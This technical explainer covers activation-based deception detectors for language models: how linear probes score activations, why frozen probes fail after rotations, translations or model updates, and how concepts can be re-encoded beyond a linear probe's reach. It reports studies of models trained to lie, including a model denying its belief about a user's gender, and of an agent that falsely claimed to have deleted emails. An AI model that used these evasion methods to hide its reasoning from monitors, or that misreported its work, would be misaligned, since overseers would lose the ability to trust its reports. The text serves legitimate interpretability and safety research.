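# Fooling a detector versus hiding knowledge from interpretability

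## What a detector reads and what a model knows

Deception detectors for language models are classifiers that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. They flag an answer when those numbers resemble the ones that accompanied false answers in earlier examples. They are part of interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. Developers hope to use them to check whether a model is being honest when its text alone isn't enough to tell. The absence of a flag is hard to interpret, because a detector can miss a lie for largely unrelated reasons.

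In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute trained a language model to treat every user as female and to deny doing so. When a user asked for a French translation of "Yesterday I went to the bakery", the model used the feminine forms *allée* and *contente*, and its reasoning trace (the working text a model writes before its answer) gave the user's gender as the reason. When a user asked whether the model believed them to be male or female, it replied that it had no information about their gender, although its reasoning trace just before that reply contained the words "I do know the user is female".

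The researchers ran several detectors on this model and on 12 others with hidden behaviours. One was a standard activation-based detector, which they scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies it catches and the share of honest replies it lets pass. Its median score was 0.85 on lies that a prompt told the models to tell, but only 0.52 on lies the models had been trained to tell, where chance is 0.5. If a developer asks the question, receives the denial, and sees no flag, what they can conclude depends on what the detector reads.

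### Activations and the residual stream

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token position it keeps a long list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. The list at one layer and one position is an activation, usually written h. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out the arithmetic for the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the list instead of replacing it:

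h after the layer = h before the layer + attention output + MLP output

The running list is the residual stream. At layer 20, it equals the token's initial vector plus everything layers 1 to 20 have added, so a later layer or a detector may still be able to read what an early layer added.

A model's knowledge may also be at a different token position from the one the detector reads. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared activations at two positions in three open chat models. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. A few tokens later, at the end of the formatting that follows every instruction, they grouped mainly by whether the model was about to refuse.

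### How a probe produces a score

The most common detector is a linear probe. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained a typical one in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. They drew on a dataset of 65,000 scenarios, each with some background facts, a question, a truthful reply and a deceptive one. They ran replies through the model, recorded the residual stream vector h at the middle layer on the last content token, and labelled each recording as truthful or deceptive. Then they fitted a logistic regression, which searches for a weight vector w, with one weight for each number in h, and a bias b that make the score w·h + b high for deceptive replies and low for truthful ones. The detector flags any reply that scores above a chosen threshold.

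A linear probe measures how far an activation lies along one direction and ignores any difference at right angles to that direction. For example, take a probe for two-number activations with weights w = (1, 2), bias b = −2 and a threshold of 2.5. The activation h = (3, 1) scores 1×3 + 2×1 − 2 = 3, so the probe flags it. The activation (5, 0) also scores 3, so the probe cannot tell the two apart. Once trained, a frozen probe keeps its weights and threshold even if the model later changes. A refitted probe is a new one that developers train on the changed model's activations.

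Some probes need far less data. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models with a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt sets off. The detector was the average activation on one set of prompts minus the average on a contrasting set, for instance the answers "yes" and "no" to a question about doing something dangerous. It separated triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly, even though it was built without any examples of the behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues thought this worked because the two groups of activations lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them. The method may therefore work less well on models where the two groups are closer together.

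### Recall and AUROC

Two numbers describe how well a detector performs, and a detector can do well on one and badly on the other. One of them, recall at a fixed false positive rate, depends on a threshold. If the threshold is set so that only 10 of 1,000 honest replies score above it, the false positive rate is 1%. If 60 of 100 deceptive replies score above the same threshold, recall is 60%.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random deceptive reply scores higher than a random honest one, so it needs no threshold. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two deceptive replies score 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The deceptive reply scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

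*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the gap. The researchers gave AI agents everyday chores in simulated apps and checked the agents' reports against the logs. One agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ran out of its query quota during an email cleanup, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. A probe for false reports reached an AUROC of 0.979, but at a 1% false positive rate it caught only 7 of the 37 runs that contained a false report (18.9%). It caught 56.8% at a 2% false positive rate and all of them at 5%.

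Even those figures overstate the probe's performance, because the false-alarm rate is per turn and the catch rate is per run. Runs averaged 16 turns, so if false alarms were independent, a 1% rate per turn would mean a false alarm in about one honest run in seven. The probe also read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed transcripts produced by Gemini models. The experiment therefore shows that a probe can detect a false report from the activations of a model reading it, but it cannot show what the Gemini models' own activations contained.

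A detector's measured performance also depends on how its threshold is set. When Cooney and colleagues re-implemented an earlier deception probe with a reported recall of at least 96% at 1% false positives, they found that the released code set the threshold using pooled scores from individual tokens, although the method called for one average score per reply. Correcting this lowered recall to 73.2%. In their own experiments, the detector with only 0.52 balanced accuracy on trained lies still had an AUROC of 0.75. Its scores tended to rank lies above honest replies, but the threshold did little to separate the two.

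### Firing, presence, extraction and use

People discussing these results often conflate four claims: that the detector fires, that the information is present in the activation, that a given class of reader can extract it, and that the model uses it to produce its output. Each of the first three can be true while the next is false.

A detector can fire on irrelevant information. Barez and colleagues note that a flexible enough probe can score well by exploiting noise in activations that contain nothing about the property in question. Much more often, a probe has learned to detect something that merely accompanied lying in its training data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking a model for 7 + 6 with the answer in square brackets, then supplying either "(13)", which is right but breaks the formatting rule, or "[11]", which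 is wrong but obeys it. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes ranked true answers below false ones, most with an AUROC under 0.2, because they had learned to flag disobedience. The exception did badly on other tests. A new probe, whose training examples included correct answers that broke an instruction, separated true from false perfectly on the same test, so the activations did contain information about whether the answer was true.

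Information can also be present where a reader cannot extract it. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) give the example of an encrypted document in *Conditional probing*. By the standard mathematical measure, it carries the same amount of information about its topic as the unencrypted version, because that measure assumes a reader with unlimited computation, who could break the encryption. The information a limited reader can extract is called usable information, and it depends on which readers one allows. A linear probe that finds nothing shows only that it could not learn a linear rule from its training data that works at that layer and position. Barez and colleagues accordingly list "not encoded" among the conclusions researchers should not draw from low probe accuracy.

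The gap between what a probe can extract and what a model uses has the longest experimental record. Experiments in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reliably recovered linguistic properties, such as tense, from models that could not use those properties for their task. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examines cases where a language model picks the wrong value from its context. In one setting, a linear probe on the last layer recovered the right value in 73.9% of those failures, 37 times the chance rate.

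To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to interfere with it. The method in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) deletes the information and watches what happens to the output. For a single probe direction w, the deletion is

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

In the two-number example, h·w and ‖w‖² are both 5, so h′ = (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1), which scores −2. Every other activation now also scores −2, so the probe can no longer tell them apart. If the model's behaviour changes, the deleted information probably mattered, provided the deletion damaged nothing else. If the behaviour stays the same, the test doesn't show whether the information matters, because the model may hold a second copy.

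Researchers can also use patching, which copies an activation from one run into another. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) applies this to image models that count objects. In the last layer, probes easily recovered the count from the tokens that covered the objects, but patching those tokens did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, patching the object tokens changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count. The middle-layer result is more worrying for anyone who relies on a detector, because it shows that a model can use information that a probe can't easily extract.

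Anyone claiming that a model uses a piece of information should also name the output it affects. Zhao and colleagues found that when a model accepted harmful requests, its activations at the last token of the instruction still represented them as harmful, so this information had not determined the reply. It did affect another output. When the researchers pushed the activations of a harmless request along the harmfulness direction and asked the model whether the request could cause harm, it tended to answer yes. Pushing them along the refusal direction tended to leave the answer at no.

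### What "knowing" means here

Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. For work on detectors, it is enough to say that a model knows a fact if its computation uses that fact across the tasks where it matters, whether or not the model reports it. Unreported knowledge is called latent knowledge, and the problem of getting a model to report it reliably is called eliciting latent knowledge.

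The definition excludes fixed responses to particular questions, which may be all that a model trained to call the sky green has learned. To rule this out for their gender-secret models, Cooney and colleagues wrote new questions in which the user's gender was relevant but not mentioned. Models built on one base model acted on the trained assumption in 60% of cases, and those built on a newer one did so in 78%. The researchers would not expect 100% even from a model that fully held the belief, because a good answer to such questions doesn't have to use it.

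Von Klinski and colleagues define a model's "default belief" as what it consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie, which they check by sampling five replies. This definition suits their experiments, where a model plays a flat-earther and denies what it would otherwise affirm. It would fail on the gender-secret model because that model's ordinary answer is false.

Both definitions face a difficulty that Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. To prove that a model knows something it denies, the experimenter must already have some way to catch the lie. Test sets therefore include only lies that show up somewhere, such as in a reasoning trace or a verb ending, and omit the best-hidden knowledge.

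### Why a detector might stay silent

Sometimes a deceptive reply contains little to detect. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a probe that separated instructed lies from truthful replies almost perfectly, but it flagged only 9% of the lies that an 8-billion-parameter model told without instruction, and 2% for a 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers hesitate to call the probe broken, because many of the missed lies were slight. In one, a logistics system's "deceptive" reply admitted, in nearly the same words as the truthful reply, that explosives had passed its checkpoint, and the probe's scores for the two replies differed by less than 0.01.

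Alternatively, the detector may never have learned to recognise that kind of lie. This is the most likely reason it failed to flag the lie in the gender-secret case. Cooney and colleagues trained a fresh probe for each model, so an outdated boundary probably isn't the cause. The probe also did little better than chance when a system prompt told the original model, which had no special training, to keep the same secret. A different probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers the follow-up question "did you lie?", had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted model but a median of only 0.65 on the trained models. In that case, the training itself may have made the lie harder to detect.

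A working detector can miss information that a model still contains for three reasons. In a representation shift, the activations have moved or rotated past a fixed detector's boundary, but the concept is as easy to read as before, so a refitted probe finds it again. In re-encoding, the network stores the same information in a form, layer or position that one kind of reader cannot use, though another might. In encrypted computation, no feasible reader can recover the information without a key, even with full access to the network.

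## Moving activations past a fixed boundary

A representation shift is the simplest way for a working detector to stop flagging anything. Suppose a probe scores every benign reply −1 and every harmful reply +1, and flags anything above 0, so it classifies every reply correctly. If a shift then lowers every score by 3, benign replies score −4 and harmful ones −2. Nothing reaches the threshold, and recall falls from 100% to 0. Every harmful reply still scores higher than every benign one, so the AUROC is still 1. Moving the threshold to −3 would make the detector perfect again.

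### Translation

The subtraction doesn't change the AUROC because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. *proxymate* (2026), a paper on proxy measurements in statistics, gives a short general proof. If g is any strictly increasing function, one score is higher than another exactly when g of the first is higher than g of the second, so the AUROC stays the same. For the same reason, a developer can't fix a probe that ranks replies badly by shifting or rescaling its scores.

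The subtraction corresponds to moving the activations. A linear probe's score is w·h + b, so subtracting 3w/‖w‖² from every activation h lowers every score by 3. For the earlier two-number probe, with w = (1, 2) and b = −2, the subtracted vector is (0.6, 1.2). The activation (3, 1) becomes (2.4, −0.2), and its score drops from 3 to 0, below the threshold of 2.5.

This movement doesn't have to disrupt the rest of the network. If a later layer computes Wh + c and every activation moves by −d, the layer can add Wd to its constant c to get the same result. Training can adjust the layers to each other in this way, but it leaves a frozen probe unchanged.

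### Rotation and change of basis

Rotating activations can harm a frozen probe more than translating them. Suppose harmful activations are at (1, 0), benign ones are at (−1, 0), and the probe's score is the first coordinate. If every activation rotates by an angle θ around the origin, the harmful ones score cos θ and the benign ones −cos θ. At 30° the gap between the scores is still 87% of its original size. At 90° both groups score 0, so the probe can't distinguish them, although a probe that used the second coordinate would separate them perfectly. A frozen probe's AUROC can therefore fall to 0.5 even when the activations have lost no information.

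A whole network can undergo such a change without any effect on its output. Take an invertible matrix S, multiply every matrix that writes to the residual stream by S, and multiply every matrix that reads from it by the inverse, S⁻¹. The stream now carries Sh where it used to carry h, and a reading matrix W computes

(W S⁻¹)(S h) = W h

which is what it computed before. As *ARO* (2026) points out in a discussion of this symmetry, the token embeddings, all the layers and the output head must share the same matrix. A layer that used a different S would add its contribution in the wrong coordinates.

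For example, let S be a quarter turn clockwise, which sends the activation (3, 1) to (1, −3). The frozen probe's score falls from 3 to 1×1 + 2×(−3) − 2 = −7. A component inside the network that used the weights (1, 2) is rotated with the stream, so its weights become (2, −1). It computes 2×1 + (−1)×(−3) = 5, the same value it got from the old activation.

Real transformers complicate this by normalising the residual stream before each attention part and each MLP reads it. The most common method today, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. *QuaRot* (2024) explains that rotating and then normalising gives the same result as normalising and then rotating, because a rotation doesn't change a vector's length. RMSNorm usually also multiplies each entry by a learned number, which would break the symmetry, but *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language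 Models* (2026) notes that one can first fold those numbers into the next weight matrix.

If a matrix S stretches some directions more than others, applying it before normalisation and undoing it afterwards changes the result. For example, dividing (3, 4) by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8). If S doubles the first number, the vector becomes (6, 4), with length 7.21. Dividing by that length and then undoing the stretch gives roughly (0.42, 0.55), which is 69% of the correct length. For (4, 3), the figure is 59%. Because the error depends on the input, no fixed change to the weights can correct it. For this reason, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) narrows its mathematical argument from general invertible matrices to orthogonal ones, which are rotations and reflections, once it includes normalisation.

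LayerNorm, an older method, first subtracts the average of the entries from each entry. This singles out the direction in which all entries are equal, and an arbitrary rotation would move that direction. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) avoids this problem by rewriting LayerNorm as a centring matrix followed by RMSNorm and folding the centring into the neighbouring weights. After that, any orthogonal matrix again gives an equivalent model.

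LayerNorm also allows one translation that leaves the input to later layers exactly unchanged, which is adding the same constant to every entry. For example, subtracting 1 from both entries of (3, 1) gives (2, 0), and centring turns both vectors into (1, −1). The frozen probe's score still falls from 3 to 0. Under RMSNorm, a translation changes each vector's length by a different amount, so later layers can compensate only approximately.

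No test of a model's behaviour could reveal an exact change of basis, because the outputs are identical for every input, but a probe refitted after the change can still find the concept. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) uses this fact to argue that a family of probes should be stable under affine changes of coordinates, meaning any invertible matrix plus a translation. The family of all linear probes is stable in this sense, though a single frozen probe is not, because if one linear probe separated the concept before the change, another will separate it afterwards. The paper also proves that any stable family small enough to count as simple must consist of polynomials of limited degree, of which linear probes are the degree-1 case.

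*QuaRot* deliberately rotates networks to make them easier to run with 4-bit numbers. Developers who had trained a probe before such a conversion would need to apply the same rotation to the probe. Nothing in ordinary training particularly favors an exact rotation of the whole network, so the symmetry shows only what is possible, and experiments are needed to find out how training affects a probe.

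### Training models against a probe

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen gave three models a direct incentive to lower a probe's score. They wanted to know whether the models would behave better or just evade the probe. The worry that models will evade probes is behind a wider dispute over training on model internals.

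Two of the models complied with harmful requests at the start. One was Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which has no built-in moderation. The other was Llama 3 8B Instruct after abliteration, which removes the directions in the activations that produce refusals. For the honesty experiments, the researchers used Qwen3-14B, which reasons in text before it answers.

They first fitted probes to tell harmful from benign text, using 750 completions of each kind. The simplest detector was a single linear probe. The most complex, which they call a non-linear polytope, applied 16 probes to transformed activations and flagged a token if any of them fired. The harmfulness detectors used only layer 19, while the dishonesty detectors used layers 20 to 35.

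Training then ran in short cycles, 50 for harmfulness and 30 for honesty. In each cycle the model wrote replies to eight prompts of the undesirable kind and eight of the desirable kind, the detector scored every token of the replies, and the researchers adjusted the model to reduce this loss:

loss = probe loss + β × KL term

For a single probe with score z, the probe loss is the average of max(0, 1 + z) over all tokens. A token adds nothing to the loss once its score is at or below −1. The KL term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It compares the trained model's next-word probabilities with the original model's on ordinary, harmless exchanges. If the original gave "yes" 80% and "no" 20%, and the trained model gives each 50%, the divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. The weight β was 16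 for Mistral and Qwen and 4 for Llama.

The example at the start of this section shows how a model could satisfy this loss without behaving any better. A harmful token that scores +1 adds 2 to the loss, and a benign token that scores −1 adds nothing. Subtracting 3 from every score reduces the loss to zero for both tokens but leaves the gap between their scores unchanged. The KL term doesn't prevent this shift because it restricts the model's outputs, not its activations.

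The researchers compared three ways of handling the probe during training. In the frozen regime, it never changed. In the continuously updated regime, they trained it further on the model's new activations after every cycle. In the retrained regime, they fitted a new probe from scratch after every cycle. For both kinds of refitting, they ran the original labelled texts through the changed model. In the example, a refitted probe would put its boundary at −3 and the harmful token would again score +1, so the translation would not help the model evade the probe.

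With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but the models kept helping with harmful requests. Their StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a reply gives real help with a harmful request, stayed above 0.40 on 100 such requests for every model and detector. Plots of the activations show that the loss fell because the scores of harmful and benign completions moved downward together until the frozen probe flagged none of the harmful ones, though the two groups remained separate.

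The table gives results for training against a single linear probe. The harmfulness columns show average StrongREJECT scores on a different set of 40 requests. The AUROC columns show how well a fresh linear probe separated harmful from benign text after that training.

| Probe during training | Mistral: harmfulness | Llama: harmfulness | Mistral: fresh-probe AUROC | Llama: fresh-probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
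| None (original model) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Frozen | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Continuously updated | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Retrained | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The frozen row is a clear case of representation shift. The frozen probe no longer flagged anything, the behaviour had improved only modestly, and a new probe of the same simple type worked as well as one had on the original model. The non-linear polytope gave similar results. The frozen version left harmfulness at 0.67 for Mistral and 0.63 for Llama, and a fresh linear probe reached 0.85 and 0.87. The continuously updated version reduced harmfulness to 0.01 and 0.05.

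The individual harmfulness figures are rough. In another of the study's tests, the continuously updated Llama model scored 0.35 on the same 40 requests, compared with 0.22 in the table, though both are far below 0.76. The AUROC figures also need care, because each is for the layer that gave the best result, and because the fresh probes were applied to existing texts from a dataset. These figures show that the trained models still represent harmfulness in text they process, but they don't directly measure how well a probe would do on the replies those models now write.

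Updated and retrained probes rotated during training, by up to about 90° from their starting direction. A probe at 90° to the original measures something the original ignores entirely, so the frozen probe could not have tracked this change. Some of the rotation may come from refitting, though, because two probes can have quite different weights even when the underlying direction is the same. Tsatsos (2026) cautions about this for similar comparisons in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*.

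### How the models' behaviour changed

The models trained against updated probes became much less harmful, but they rarely refused requests outright. When another language model sorted the replies into categories, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of replies from the versions selected for further testing. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the altered Llama said that a "bomb" in cooking is a very tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. It responded to a request for a script to mine cryptocurrency secretly on someone else's computer with code that looked plausible but could not have worked.

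Many other replies were broken, and these made up a large share of the total, particularly for Mistral. One reply to a request for help posting fake customer reviews was an opening line followed by the numbers 1 to 61, and a reply about hiding income repeated a single sentence. A string of numbers gets a very good harmfulness score, so part of the improvement in the table reflects a model that could no longer answer such requests coherently. The loss penalises certain activations but doesn't describe a good reply. The models did not become noticeably more reluctant to help with harmless requests. On 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, they refused fully or partly at most 6% of the time.

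When the researchers fitted a fresh probe and scored a recipe similar to the bomb recipe word by word, the highest scores fell on the word "bomb". This is consistent with the model still representing the harmful reading of the request, but the probe may simply have been responding to a word that is common in harmful text.

The honesty results were cleaner. The researchers tested Qwen3-14B on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that measures whether a model under pressure contradicts the view it gives in a neutral setting. The share of honest answers rose from 0.47 before training to 0.63 with an updated linear probe, 0.70 with the non-linear polytope, and 0.75 with a polytope of linear probes. Scores for general knowledge, mathematics and instruction following held up, and replies stayed coherent. The original model, playing a public relations assistant for the Church of Scientology, denied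 that members had targeted critics, while the version trained against a linear probe answered "yes".

Those figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers picked the training step with the highest MASK score among those that preserved the model's general abilities. With only 100 prompts, the best of about 30 steps tends to look better than it is. The gains were also uneven. Training against the linear probe raised honesty from 0.17 to 0.50 on requests for disinformation, but honesty on prompts about statistics stayed at 0.60.

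A fresh linear probe still separated honest from dishonest text with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when tested on the same kind of data it was trained on. On MASK prompts, a fresh probe had an AUROC of only 0.73 on the original model and 0.69 to 0.72 on the trained ones. Dishonesty on those prompts was already hard to read in the original model, and training the models made it only slightly harder.

Two further tests help show how deep the change in harmfulness went. Repeating the abliteration procedure on models trained against continuously updated probes changed their harmfulness by between −0.03 and +0.07, but raised the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.09 to 0.76. After further training on 400 ordinary, harmless conversations, the standard Llama barely changed, at 0.12, but a version trained against the updated polytope rose from 0.09 to 0.83. The researchers suggest, but did not test,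 that the later training overrode a small adjustment to a model that was still harmful underneath.

### Drift without any pressure to hide

Frozen probes also fail when nobody is training against them. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied 16 public language model updates, such as from a base model to its chat version or from one release to the next. For each update, they trained a linear probe for harmful prompts on the older model, set the threshold so that it flagged 1% of benign prompts, and applied the probe and threshold unchanged to the newer model.

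They made 18 comparisons, including tests of two of the updates on a second dataset. False alarms at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell to about a twentieth of their previous level in one. Yet no AUROC changed by more than 0.0058, so a developer who checked only the AUROC would have missed these changes.

In all ten cases where false alarms increased, the probe also caught more harmful prompts. The largest change was between the base and chat versions of Mistral 7B, where false alarms rose from 1.01% to 15.12% and recall rose from 40% to 79%. Between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of the Mistral chat model, however, recall fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while the AUROC barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973. Version 0.2 was an ordinary public release that also changed how the model handles word positions, so a sudden loss of recall after an update is weak evidence that a model has learned to hide anything.

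Thresholds set for a low false positive rate are especially fragile. Suppose benign scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that 1% of benign prompts score above a threshold of 2.33. If an update raises the mean by 1, about 9% cross the threshold. If it lowers the mean by 1, only about 0.04% do. If the mean stays at 0 but the standard deviation rises to 1.5, about 6% do.

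Shire and Kim needed both the mean and the spread of the scores to explain the change in false alarms. They took each benign prompt's old score, shifted and stretched the whole set to match the new mean and standard deviation, and counted how many scores now crossed the threshold. In the second half of the study, this predicted the change in false alarms to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 cases, which covered several layers of each model. Shifting alone was this accurate in 73.0% of cases. Among the 22 cases where the false-alarm rate had moved appreciably, the combined method succeeded in 17 and shifting alone in 9. Shifting and stretching the scores preserves their order, which also explains why the AUROC hardly changed.

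The shifts were not aimed at the probe. When the researchers fine-tuned a Mistral base model on safety data, the average benign activation moved almost at right angles to the probe's direction. In one run, the cosine of the angle between them was only 0.046. But the movement was about 25 units long, measured in standard deviations of the activations' entries, so it still shifted activations more than one unit along the probe's direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a large change unrelated to the probe can still push scores across its threshold.

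The false-alarm rate also depended on the kind of training. After 100 steps, the rate at the worst layer was 1.4 times its target when the model was trained on general instructions and 10.5 times when it was trained on a safety dataset. For the updates in the first half of the study, recomputing the threshold from stored benign prompts brought the rate back to within a few percent of its target, without any new labels.

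Distillation, in which developers train a model on text written by a stronger one, is a heavier intervention than most fine-tuning. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful prompts on four base models and applied them to two successors of each, a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and the developer's own chat model. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17° to 35° in the successors, but the probes' AUROC on the main test prompts changed only by between −0.011 and +0.027. Directions unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts under distillation, so the rotation wasn't specific to the concept the probes were trained to detect.

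The distilled models kept more of the separation than expected from the angle of rotation. If the two groups were round clouds and rotation were the only change, a probe would retain cos θ of the separation, or 82% to 86% at the angles Tsatsos found. The probes retained 88% to 98%, probably because some of the rotation was in directions the probe ignores. Tsatsos treats this pattern as exploratory because he had only four distilled models.

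The scores still moved. He tested the probes at their default threshold of zero on benign prompts that sound dangerous, and they wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled models. He had not set this threshold to produce a particular false-alarm rate, so the comparison is less direct than Shire and Kim's. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharper version of the problem. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, frozen probes had AUROCs of 0.750 to 0.995, but their old thresholds were at most 60% accurate in 49 of 72 tests.

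However, a model update can make a probe's rankings less accurate. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested frozen probes for four properties on two chat models after 12 kinds of update. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of tests. Fine-tuning with small add-on matrices (LoRA) did so in 43%, and the same fine-tuning on a quantised model did so in 54%. Drops of this size occurred in 57% of tests of probes for personal information, but in only 8% of tests of probes that distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them.

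Differences in method may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. Shire and Kim averaged activations over the whole prompt and reported their main results for the layer where each probe worked best. Duan used activations from only the last token, at six fixed layers. Shire and Kim also saw larger losses at other layers, up to 0.11.

Even where the ranking had deteriorated, the information was usually still there. Duan trained new probes on the updated models in 42 cases, and they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. In a separate set of 111 cases that needed repair, he kept the old probe and fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones, using unlabelled prompts run through both models. In every case, the old probe either regained at least half of the lost AUROC or returned to an AUROC above 0.70. Random rotations and mismatched pairs of activations,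 used as controls, made the probes worse.

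## Storing the same information in a form the detector cannot use

Refitting a probe restores detection after a representation shift, but not after re-encoding, because no detector of the same kind can extract the concept from the activations it sees. Describing this precisely requires a measure of information that depends on the kind of detector extracting it.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, built such a measure from a guessing game. A reader sees an activation X and assigns a probability to each possible value of a concept Y. It then pays −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the true value. A 50% guess costs 1 bit, a confident correct guess costs almost nothing, and a confident wrong guess costs a lot. The usable information is

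I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

Here V is the class of allowed readers, such as all logistic probes. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average loss a reader in V can achieve when given the activation. H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss without the activation, when a reader must output the same probabilities every time. The difference is the number of bits by which the activation reduces the lowest achievable loss.

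Suppose a model lies in half its replies. Without the activation, a reader can only assign a 50% probability to each label, which gives a log loss of 1 bit per reply. If the best probe assigns 90% to the right label every time, its log loss is 0.15 bits, so the usable information is 0.85 bits.

Xu and colleagues also require that readers be able to ignore the activation. A logistic probe can do this by setting its weights to zero and keeping its bias. Access to the activation therefore never makes the best reader's predictions worse, so usable information is never negative.

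If V contains every possible function, it contains the one that gives the true probability of each value of Y for each activation. No other function has a lower average log loss. H_V(Y|X) then equals Shannon's conditional entropy, and I_V equals ordinary mutual information, or Shannon information.

Computation can't increase Shannon information. If a reader predicts Y well from t(X), where t is any computation on the activation X, then a combined reader can start from X, apply t, and make the same prediction. If every function is allowed, so is the combined reader, and t(X) offers nothing that X didn't. But if V contains only linear probes and t is not linear, the combined reader is outside V, and t(X) can hold usable information that X lacks. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of a code that maps every sentence to its own integer. The integer has the same Shannon information about grammar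 as a language model's activations for that sentence, but a simple probe can extract far more of it from the activations.

Translating or rotating the representation leaves I_V unchanged for linear probes. Re-encoding the concept lowers I_V for the detector's class, but a probe from a larger class, or one from the same class applied elsewhere in the network, can still recover it.

*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2022) measures I_V by training one model on the real inputs and another on blank inputs, then comparing their average losses on new examples. Training may miss the best model in the class, so apart from sampling error the estimate can only be too low, which makes a low value weaker evidence than a high one.

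### A concept stored in two numbers

Let c be 1 when a reply is a lie and 0 when it is honest, with each equally likely. Suppose the network also has a random bit r, unrelated to c, and stores the pair (r, s), where s = c XOR r. This means s is 1 when exactly one of c and r is 1, and 0 otherwise.

| c | r | s = c XOR r | Stored pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (honest) | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 0 (honest) | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) |
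| 1 (lie) | 0 | 1 | (0, 1) |
| 1 (lie) | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) |

The two numbers match for honest replies and differ for lies, so the pair determines c and carries one bit of Shannon information about it. Either number alone carries none, since each has a 50% chance of being 1 whether or not the reply is a lie.

Honest pairs and lies have the same average, (½, ½). A logistic probe computes a score z = w₁r + w₂s + b and turns it into a probability, so the average score is the same for both classes whatever the weights. The loss is a convex function of the score (its graph curves upward), so spreading scores out around their average can't reduce the average loss. The best probe therefore gives every pair a score of 0, which is a 50% guess. H_V(c | pair) is then 1 bit, the same as H_V(c), so the usable information is zero. *LEACE* (2023) proves more generally that linear predictors can't improve on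 a constant under any convex loss if and only if all classes have the same mean.

Ranking the pairs by their scores along a direction also fails to separate the classes. Each pair has an opposite in its own class, with (0, 0) opposite (1, 1) and (0, 1) opposite (1, 0). Swapping every pair with its opposite leaves both classes unchanged but reverses the order of the scores along any direction. The AUROC therefore equals one minus itself, so it is 0.5 for every direction.

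Even so, a linear probe with a threshold can classify three of the four pairs correctly. If it computes z = 2r + 2s − 1 and flags anything above 0, the scores are −1 for (0, 0), 1 for each of the two lies, and 3 for (1, 1), so the only error is a false alarm on (1, 1). This probe detects only whether at least one of the stored numbers is 1. A probe can reach the same 75% accuracy on the XOR of any two independent, evenly balanced bits that it can read separately, even if the network never uses the XOR, so the baseline for accuracy should be 75%, not 50%. The probe's probabilities are worse than a constant guess of 50%, which has a log loss of 1 bit. Their log loss is 0.45 bits on each of the three pairs the probe classifies correctly and 4.4 bits on (1, 1), an average of 1.44 bits.

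A linear score can still be useful when the usable information is zero. A detector that computes r − s and flags anything above 0.5 flags only (1, 0), so it catches half the lies with no false alarms. The threshold is a non-linear step, which puts the detector slightly outside the class of logistic probes. Logistic training wouldn't find this detector, because it settles on zero weights, but someone looking for it could.

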